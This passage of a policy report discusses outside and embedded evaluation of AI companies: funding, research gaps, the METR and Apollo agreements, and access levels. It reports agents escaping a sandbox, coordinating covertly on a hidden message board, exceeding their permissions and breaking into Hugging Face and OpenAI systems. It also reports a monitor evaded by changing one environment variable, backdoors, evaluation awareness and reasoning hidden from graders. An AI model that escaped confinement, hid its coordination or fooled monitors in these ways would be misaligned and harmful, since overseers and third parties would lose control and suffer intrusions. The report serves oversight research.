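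Existing funding could cover many short examinations of the leading developers, but not permanent inspection of all of them. Most of it comes from donors, who can change their minds. Public funds are not an obvious replacement. According to the Brookings article, the US government spent $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, roughly what Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Most of that federal money had nothing to do with reviewing companies.

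### What the outside researchers study

More outside researchers help only with the subjects they choose to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The study divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. By this count, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, or 2.3 academic papers for every company paper.

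Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and known harms. In the table, a ratio above 2.3 means academics devoted a larger share of their papers to the subject than companies did.

| Subject | Academic papers | Company papers | Academic papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
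| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

The companies focus most on whether the product gives correct answers, which customers notice. Academics pay more attention to medicine and misinformation, where someone other than the customer may suffer the harm. Strauss and colleagues also write that only academics now pay attention to research on ethics and bias. If that is right, a company that closes its fairness team can't count on other companies' published work to replace it.

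But academics don't study these eight subjects much either. Together the subjects account for 6% of academic papers and 4% of company papers. None of the papers on persuasion and similar effects dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers than academics did to safety and reliability in general (16% against 12%), mostly because of their work on alignment and testing. Company papers also average 78 citations each, against 22 for academic papers, so companies have a large influence on what the field considers important.

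These counts are rough. They miss any study of patients that used none of the search terms, and a company's fairness team may fix a problem without publishing anything. The sample also leaves out METR, Apollo Research and every university outside the United States. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the academic figure may be low because companies keep the records of how people use their products. An academic can't easily study addiction to chatbots without those records.

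### Whether fairness gets its share of the money

The largest recent grants to individual organisations suggest that catastrophic risk attracts more outside money than fairness, labour or culture. METR raised $71 million in six months for work on autonomous AI and loss of control. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, received $2 million in February 2026 from a programme called Humanity AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *MacArthur Foundation*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AI Now's is a single grant and METR's is everything it raised in that period.

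Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, makes the picture less clear. It has pledged $500 million over five years, a figure that Longterm Wiki's *Humanity AI — Total Funding Raised* checked against the coalition's press release. The average of $100 million a year is more than most evaluators of catastrophic risk have ever raised, but it is unclear how much will pay for testing AI systems rather than education or advocacy. Some funding for work on catastrophic risk also pays for things other than safety tests. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but Epoch AI mainly measures and forecasts the progress of AI. Without a count of grants by subject, we can say only that these examples include no outside evaluator of fairness as well funded as METR.

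Fairness testing may not need an in-house team. A test for loss of control may require weeks of work with an unreleased model, but many fairness tests need only a set of questions and an ordinary account. The nurse's test took 400 queries. Singh and colleagues used exam questions and open models. Gebru and Buolamwini's work on facial analysis also needed no access to the companies' internal systems.

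Although the computing for the test costs little, someone who speaks the dialect has to write the questions and a doctor has to judge the answers, and both ought to be paid. Someone also has to repeat the test after every update. An academic can publish a dialect study once, but a journal is unlikely to want the same study again, and a university rarely rewards anyone for repeating it. An employee can run the test each week as part of the job. For outsiders to take this over, somebody would have to fund a permanent staff.

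The argument from low costs also works better for fairness than for labour or culture. Mire and colleagues used test prompts to show that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English. To learn whether people who talk every day to chatbots trained with such models gradually stop writing in their own dialect, researchers would have to follow them for years. A study of whether translators earn less because their clients now use AI would need pay records from before and after the change, which test prompts can't supply.

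## Outside evaluators working inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and sees some or all of what its employees see, but has a different employer. Supporters of this arrangement want to combine an employee's knowledge with an outsider's independence.

Apollo Research cites an incident from July 2026 to argue that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. OpenAI was testing internal models when they escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research says that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outsiders who can only query the finished model also can't examine what the company lets a model reach or how closely staff watch it, and both affect how far a misbehaving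 model gets.

### Two trials

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR had already tried embedding on a small scale. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. In one case, changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts, made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that Anthropic was much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An ordinary outsider would probably never have found it, and Anthropic's staff, who had that knowledge, had missed it. The staff might have noticed it later, but this is still better evidence for bringing in a new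 reviewer than most of what supporters of outside review can offer.

The second trial was less successful. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could ask staff how OpenAI had compiled its data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set proved limited. But they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

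Companies have their own reasons to prefer evaluators on site. Charnock and colleagues point out that remote testing can mean sending login details for sensitive systems over the internet, while an evaluator in the office can use a company laptop in a supervised room. An evaluator on site will also overhear things they could later take to a competitor, but a contract can require a waiting period before they join one. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with a strong enough restriction, an evaluator could in some respects be a smaller risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be able to move to a competitor without waiting.

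### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman each voluntarily promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. The two companies then set up quite different arrangements.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access inside the company. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it would show the material to evaluators and have them publish evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools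 and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal computations of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects the published terms and comments on them.

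| Term | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six from Apollo Research, plus staff from the other three |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Safety practices and commitments, incidents, and the alignment of models and training | Agreed subjects for each organisation, mainly alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
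| What they may see | Internal tools and systems, almost as Anthropic's risk-assessment team does | Some models, checkpoints, code, data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment |
| Who sets the questions | Amodei's pledge gives evaluators a broad role and names no particular model | OpenAI and each organisation agree a subject; METR then sets its own priorities within one training run |
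| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can't veto them | Apollo Research and Transluce publish reports, but Transluce can't include results on internal-only models |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic may require some redactions, and METR may say that it did | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, and wants time to fix problems before publication |

Both arrangements give evaluators more freedom than METR had in June, when OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

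The OpenAI agreements are narrow but can allow detailed investigation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run, the model's attempts at tasks, and the monitoring records. Perhaps few people at OpenAI will look at all of these together. Goodfire's work is closer to a service for OpenAI, whose researchers will be the main readers of its findings and will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

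### What Apollo Research will test

Apollo's team is looking for subversion, which means attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of work. They match four claims from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), an article it published six weeks earlier. There, Apollo argued that a developer must be able to make all four confidently in order to continue developing frontier AI safely:

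- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- No model has attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims depend on one another. A record of no observed subversion attempts at OpenAI would be reassuring only if its staff or monitors would have noticed an attempt. In Google's experimental training run, for example, someone who read only the model's reasoning would have missed many of its shortcuts.

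For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to the training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. One clear attempt at subversion in these records would disprove the claim that no model has attempted it. But Apollo can't prove that claim from a selection of records, so a favourable report will mean only that six capable people found no attempt in four months of looking. Apollo plans to publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims, each including the questions Apollo could not assess.

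### What employees tell the evaluators

Employees learn much of what they know by talking to colleagues. For example, if anyone at OpenAI had noticed that the company was accidentally grading reasoning, an engineer might have mentioned it over lunch.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator about a new case of this. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo could first ask for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could look for the grader's settings in the training records. Without access to those records, it would have to leave the finding out. It could still say publicly that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions, so readers would know that something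 was missing but not what it was.

The rule isn't unreasonable, since engineers can be wrong about projects they don't work on and a published report shouldn't repeat a lunchtime remark as fact. The greater difficulty is that the conversation may never happen. NPR reported that OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak with evaluators, and that if anyone else approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a problem probably won't want OpenAI involved. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally.

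Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots". She added that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

### What reaches the public

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

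METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which helps readers judge how much is missing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about what it meant. Readers can't weigh those interpretations themselves, so they have to trust METR's.

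Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older, stricter agreement, which let Anthropic veto publication entirely. Anthropic still made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. This is probably because the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report on the risks of its models, so they had little confidential information to reveal. If so, deeper access will improve an evaluator's conclusions but make them harder for anyone else to check.

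Transluce faces a stricter limit at OpenAI. It will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but it can't publish results on any such model. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The limit on publishing leaves a significant gap, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal.

### What evaluators asked for

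The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluation, set out its requirements in an open letter on 18 September, after the chief executives' pledges but before either company had announced terms. More than 100 people signed the letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Joy Buolamwini, who tested commercial facial-analysis systems with Timnit Gebru. Staff from METR and Transluce signed too, in a personal capacity, though their employers stood to gain from good terms.

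The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Anthropic's arrangement comes close to this, but OpenAI's doesn't. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined, which may make refusals more embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues would have companies grant evaluators' requests by default, unless they give the evaluators a specific reason for refusing.

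Another of the Forum's conditions is that companies should embed several organisations with different expertise. OpenAI does better on this than Anthropic because it has four, though all of them work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and none on fairness. At Anthropic, a mistake by METR may go unnoticed if nobody else has similar access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and has begun discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

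The letter also asks that evaluators be independent and keep editorial control, and that companies let them publish evidence as well as findings. It accepts redactions that protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, but calls for a time limit on the redaction process. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment was broader, even if the company used it only to protect trade secrets.

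The last condition is protection from retaliation, such as the lawsuits and loss of funding that the signatories mention. A company running a short pilot could also retaliate less visibly, by not arranging another one. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was punishing an unflattering report or had simply decided not to continue.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a minimal starting point for work on scheming, where evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. The four claims in the OpenAI pilot follow this design. Apollo warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The Forum's letter would let evaluators contact the company's board directly, but would not give them a vote. Charnock and colleagues propose making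 one senior employee formally accountable for the company's response, and having the company publish which recommendations it will adopt. The company could still ignore a finding, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements. He thinks the company picked four good organisations for valuable work when nobody was forcing it to. But he says the terms do not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September, and that OpenAI appears to be retreating from it.

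OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic, which also signed the accord, describes it as a commitment to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise under the accord with four narrow agreements and still not give evaluators employee-like access.

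Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true of METR's access to the large training run, but employees aren't usually restricted to one subject and a list of approved colleagues. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, so the first claim is fair only in the sense that no standards are binding. The second claim has some support, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they haven't settled the details. For now, the agreements don't deliver what Altman promised.

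### The comparison with bank examiners

In his September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The daily arrangements are quite similar. Charnock and colleagues note that a bank under inspection by the European Central Bank must provide a lockable office and workstations, and that the inspectors get read-only access to relevant systems. In the United States, certain senior examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods.

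Embedded evaluators have less power than bank examiners when a company refuses them access. The law gives bank examiners a right to see loan files, and the public authority they work for can order a bank to comply and penalise it if it doesn't. If an AI company refuses to show an embedded evaluator the logs of a training run, the evaluator can complain to executives and, at OpenAI, to the board's Safety and Security Committee. After that, the evaluator can tell the public about the refusal or leave. A bank also can't end an examination because it dislikes the results, whereas Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts with AI evaluators could reassure developers by letting them withdraw before publication.

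In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the point about authority still applies. Anthropic chose to give up its veto over METR's reports, and no law prevents it from asking for the veto back in a later agreement.

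Embedded evaluators do have one advantage over bank examiners. Examiners' reports are normally confidential, so depositors rarely learn what examiners thought of their bank. METR publishes its conclusions, and NPR reported that its assessment of Anthropic's use of AI in research led some people to call for new regulation. Public pressure is METR's main means of enforcement, whereas an examiner can rely on the authority's legal powers. To narrow this difference, Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators take especially serious concerns to a government body when nothing else has worked, but that body would need legal powers to act on them.

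### Which tasks embedded evaluators can take over

Embedded evaluators can take over some of the work of finding problems. In three weeks at Anthropic, METR found faults that could not be found without inside knowledge. But embedded evaluators look only for problems that fall within their agreement with the company and their own expertise. If the maker of the health chatbot embedded Apollo Research for four months, the team could check whether the model was hiding its aims, but probably wouldn't look for the dialect gap. The company would need people who work on fairness to do that, either embedded or on its own staff.

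Evaluators can also judge how serious a problem is, and this may be their most valuable contribution. They have much of the company's information without its interest in a reassuring answer. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

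The company still decides whether to release a system. Apollo believes that a developer can't safely continue unless it can make all four claims, but if Apollo disproved one, OpenAI's management would decide what to do next. An evaluator working inside the company may influence that decision earlier than an academic could, and may know whom to persuade.

Employees also remain responsible for repairs, though an outside evaluator with access to the live system can test whether a proposed fix works. Goodfire goes further by giving OpenAI's researchers findings they can use to change the training. However, the more an outside organisation helps build a safeguard, the less independent its later judgement of that safeguard will be.

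Outside evaluators can catch a problem that returns only if they stay at the company. AI companies change their models, tools and permissions constantly, so Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Anthropic's ongoing arrangement suits this better than OpenAI's pilots. A METR employee who found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring could retest the repair after each update. Transluce's staff will leave OpenAI after six weeks and Apollo's after four months, after which OpenAI's own employees will have to notice if an old fault returns.

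## Whether outsiders can see enough, early enough

An outside evaluator may get excellent access too late to use it, or get early access but see very little. Companies decide how much evaluators can see and when, and they worry that deeper or earlier access will expose their secrets.

### What each kind of access allows

Black-box access is enough to find frequent faults. The nurse, for example, needed only 400 queries to find the health chatbot's dialect gap. Rare faults take many more queries to find. If the chatbot tells one in 10,000 people with chest pain to rest, a tester who can only read its answers needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

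A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. An evaluator who can see those probabilities needs to ask a question only once to learn how likely the chatbot is to begin its answer with a particular word, such as "Rest". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class seeing these probabilities as grey-box access, along with being able to fine-tune a model on the evaluator's own examples. Fine-tuning helps when a model refuses a request, because the refusal doesn't show whether the model has the dangerous knowledge. If a little extra training makes the model answer well, it probably had the knowledge already.

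White-box access lets evaluators inspect a model's weights and watch its internal activity. They can look for activity that accompanies lying, for example, or change the activity and see what the model does next. To find out how the model came to behave that way, they need its training data. With the chatbot's data, an evaluator could count the example conversations in African American English and check whether the data already included any planned test questions.

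Internal documents show what the company has tried. A company may have tested a model only with its safety filters on, which makes the model look safer than it will be once someone bypasses them. A full test report would reveal this, but outside evaluators may have to accept less. In 2025, OpenAI gave METR a written assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. OpenAI also commissions methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess how it tests for risks and interprets the results.

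Evaluators can request only the documents they know exist, and staff don't write down everything they know, so evaluators also need to talk to staff.

### Why queries may not be enough

In 2024, auditors of leading AI systems could mostly only query them. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and his co-authors argued that year that querying was not enough for a rigorous audit. Apollo Research, which contributed to the work, summarised it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Apollo wanted audits to establish both how a model behaves and why.

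Part of the argument is that nobody can try every input. Suppose someone tampered with the chatbot's training data so that it recommends a dangerous dose whenever a question contains a particular misspelling of a drug's name. Testers could ask a million questions and never type that misspelling. Researchers call such hidden triggers backdoors, and black-box methods have a poor record of detecting them. An evaluator who could inspect the model and its training data could search for backdoors there too.

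In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) tried to recover harmful knowledge from language models that had been trained to forget it. They compared five attacks that changed only the model's input with six that tampered with its internal activity or its weights. Fine-tuning undid even the best forgetting methods within 16 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The success of the tampering also gave a cautious estimate of how well other input attacks would work, so an evaluator who tampers with a model gets some warning about prompts that nobody has tried yet.

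The public usually can't tamper with a closed model, so the 16 steps matter most for models that anyone can download or that a thief might steal. The evidence for white-box testing also comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried such testing on a closed model. Casper also co-wrote both later papers, so the three papers aren't independent support.

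The case for deeper access has become stronger as models have learned to recognise tests. In May 2026, Apollo Research warned that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well during evaluation and differently once in use. Asking more questions won't help if the model recognises all of them as tests. White-box access might help if evaluators can find the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Apollo had already raised this doubt about the low rate of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had less than a week to evaluate.

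### How long evaluators get

UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR wrote in April 2025 that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time, and that more effort would probably get better performance from the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS, says that METR, Apollo Research and US CAISI all lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

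Evaluators can run their existing tests and find obvious faults in one to three weeks. They usually don't have time to design new tests, build the software that lets a model use tools, or repeat a test that went wrong. If a model fails a hacking task because the evaluator's software cut it off after ten minutes, the evaluator may report that the model can't hack. A model can also look more dangerous than it is if nobody has time to rerun a surprising result.

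Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. As of January 2026, no leading company appeared to have given evaluators more than that. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including at least 20 business days. These levels describe what a company provides, unlike Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, which describe how much an audit can establish.

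| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its raw reasoning, try earlier checkpoints and a version without safety training, switch filters off | Hidden standing instructions, sensitive topics in the training data, details of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
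| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see word probabilities | Also its test methods and the model's settings in use | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect all its internal activity and choose the objective for fine-tuning | Also the contents of its datasets, full internal test reports, staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the results |

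Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could clearly provide AL2 access. Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than an ordinary customer gets. This scheme still classes it as black-box access because evaluators can't see inside the model.

A company that can't give evaluators 20 days can partly compensate by giving them deeper access. Seeing word probabilities, for instance, lets them get a precise result from fewer runs. But some kinds of access have no substitute. An evaluator could read every document the company has and still miss a backdoor that only inspecting the model would reveal.

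Longer tests can also delay a release, and if the company keeps changing the model during those 20 days, the evaluators may describe a version that nobody will use.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face incident

Access before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident, or might never have come. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but the behaviour behind the attack began two months earlier.

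OpenAI runs many agents in sandboxes without internet access. To let them install software, it gave them access to Artifactory, a software store on its own servers that could reach the internet. Agents in training runs discovered that they could leave messages for each other there. In July, OpenAI set agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack.

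Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 26 May | One reached the internet through Artifactory | In late May, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
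| 26 June | Some gained administrator access to Artifactory | Nothing more, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy use crashed Artifactory | The security team opened an incident, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board |
| 8 July | They regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory and resumed its tests |
| 10–13 July | They found login credentials for Hugging Face and broke into its systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
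| 13–19 July | They attacked OpenAI's own internal networks | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An OpenAI alert went off on 19 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face found out they were investigating the same event. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that its agents were the attackers.

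Hugging Face raised the alarm publicly three days before OpenAI's alert, without any access to OpenAI. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own AI-assisted detection system first detected the attack. But Hugging Face could see only the harm to its own systems, and by then it was too late to prevent that harm.

The timeline supports Apollo Research's objection to testing only the final checkpoint. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, so a rule requiring outside testing before release would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part. Someone who gave Sol impossible tasks and plenty of time might have learned that it was inclined to cheat, but not that it could escape the sandbox through Artifactory. White-box access to the model wouldn't have revealed this escape route either, because the weakness was in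 the software around the model.

An outsider with access to the training run would have had a better chance. When OpenAI later reviewed a run that contributed to the main model, it found that agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and ways around the limits of their tools. Agents that were supposed to work alone had also messaged each other more often. But by then OpenAI had improved its monitor using what it learned from the incident, and an evaluator reading the same records in May would not have known what to look for.

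OpenAI's internal team saw warning signs in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The team had enough access, but what it saw did not reach the people who handled the crash in July. An outside evaluator might have told different people or taken the signs more seriously, but nothing in the record shows that it would have. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when an outside test of the monitoring began.

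### What METR was allowed to see

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms on which METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack. The investigators could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July and answer seven questions, including how the agents collaborated and whether they tried to hide their actions.

The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to repair them. The investigators could therefore describe the attack in detail but could not establish whether OpenAI should have stopped it in May. For the earlier events, the public has OpenAI's account, which the company says it checked with help from outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

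Within that scope, the investigators' access improved over three visits. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. METR thinks the agents in the final dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack.

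METR also corrected mistakes on its later visits. It had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, meant a stage of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, it learned that this was an agent's name. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't query the main model either, because it had locked the model away after the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also limited that report to 30 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, while METR's private report contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

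METR wants investigators in future cases to be able to run automated searches over training data to learn how often similar behaviour occurred there, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A more thorough investigation could involve retraining a model without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

### Testing while training continues

Evaluators were already asking for earlier access before the incident. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside could. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-author of the paper and head of Apollo Research, told Axios, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A model inside a company may already have access to valuable code and computers,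 and may help train its successor.

Testing during training could also catch behaviour that later disappears from view. Suppose that in the third week a model's reasoning starts to include ways to fool its grader. The developer notices and adds examples of better reasoning. By the sixth week, the model no longer mentions the grader. As in Google's training run, it may have stopped writing about the behaviour without stopping the behaviour itself, and testing only the final checkpoint might not reveal whether it has.

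Apollo Research proposes three kinds of outside assessment for this problem. Evaluators could test checkpoints from throughout the run, including the third week in this case. They could inspect the training data and the model's attempts at its tasks to learn whether training had rewarded the behaviour. They could also review a record of what the developer noticed and how it responded. Each response might be sensible on its own, but a developer that keeps adding examples of nicer reasoning whenever it sees something alarming may in effect be training the model to hide its thoughts.

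Apollo doesn't expect this work to delay releases, because it can be done during training. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training than in the final checkpoint, but thinks this is likely enough to justify the work. Its current pilot at OpenAI covers training, though with restricted access. Researchers at Nightingale think the restrictions could prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

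METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, examined models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at an earlier stage than most outside tests do. The podcaster Robert Wiblin calls it the first systematic study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. It was also an early use of AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires evaluators to have enough technical access to assess whatever they are testing. But even a good assessment of a company's internal models can go out of date within days. An OpenAI agent left the first note in Artifactory only a week before the report was published, almost certainly too late for METR to consider it.

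UK AISI suggests testing a system again after release if the company significantly changes it, such as by adding web search, or if research elsewhere gives users new ways to draw out the model's abilities. The health chatbot's maker might need a new test because of a technique someone else published.

### Protecting the company's secrets

Deeper access carries risks for developers. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator may work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and with white-box access perhaps reconstruct some of its weights. An evaluator who learns how to get round a safeguard could misuse that knowledge or leak it. Company staff also have to set up accounts and answer questions, often just before a launch, when they are busiest.

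Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with methods other industries already use. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators run approved operations on them. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record which files each evaluator opened. A single liaison can handle the evaluators' requests, so fewer engineers have to stop work.

How well these protections work depends on the kind of secret. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from those that fit in a few sentences. Competitors could use a model's reasoning to train an imitation, for example, but they would need a great deal of it. A company can let evaluators read transcripts on its own computers and limit how much data leaves them. Those limits wouldn't protect a training method that an evaluator could describe from memory. For such secrets, Apollo relies on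 nondisclosure agreements, and points out that financial auditors and security firms already handle valuable secrets.

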